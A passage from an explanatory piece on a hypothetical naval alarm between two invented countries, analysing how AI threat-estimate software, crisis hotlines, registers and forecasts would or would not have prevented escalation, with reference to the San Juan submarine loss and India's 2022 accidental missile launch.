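But a country that has just lost a ship might well disperse its launchers in self-defence, say 70% of the time. If Arden's officers had known about the sinking, the dispersal would have raised their estimate only to about 11%. Belmark's director mentions the sinking at minute 18, but the duty officer may not believe the report, and the software does not process telephone calls, so the screen will keep showing 47% until someone enters the new fact.

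A crisis centre would have helped most here. Belmark's officer could have told Arden's about the beacon within a few minutes, and Arden's officer could have asked the rescue network to confirm it. An agreement on uncrewed vessels might have prevented the alarm by requiring any vessel without a link to stop and show a warning light. A register could have helped months earlier, if another navy had reported that its vessels gather around a lost vessel in a way that looks like an attack.

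The inspection agency would have made no difference, because both AI systems worked as their designers intended. The test ban network would not have settled the matter in time either. Its underwater microphones picked up a signal from the Argentine submarine *San Juan* in 2017, but Argentina received the analysis about a week after the submarine was lost.

A conflict forecast could have made things worse by persuading Arden's officers that war was likely that month. They might then have started from an estimate of 30% instead of 10%, and the same launchers would have raised it to about 77%, above the 60% threshold for striking first in the earlier example.

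The hour ends well partly because Arden's engineers find the fault quickly and their government lets them admit it. In 2022, India took two days to acknowledge that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan.
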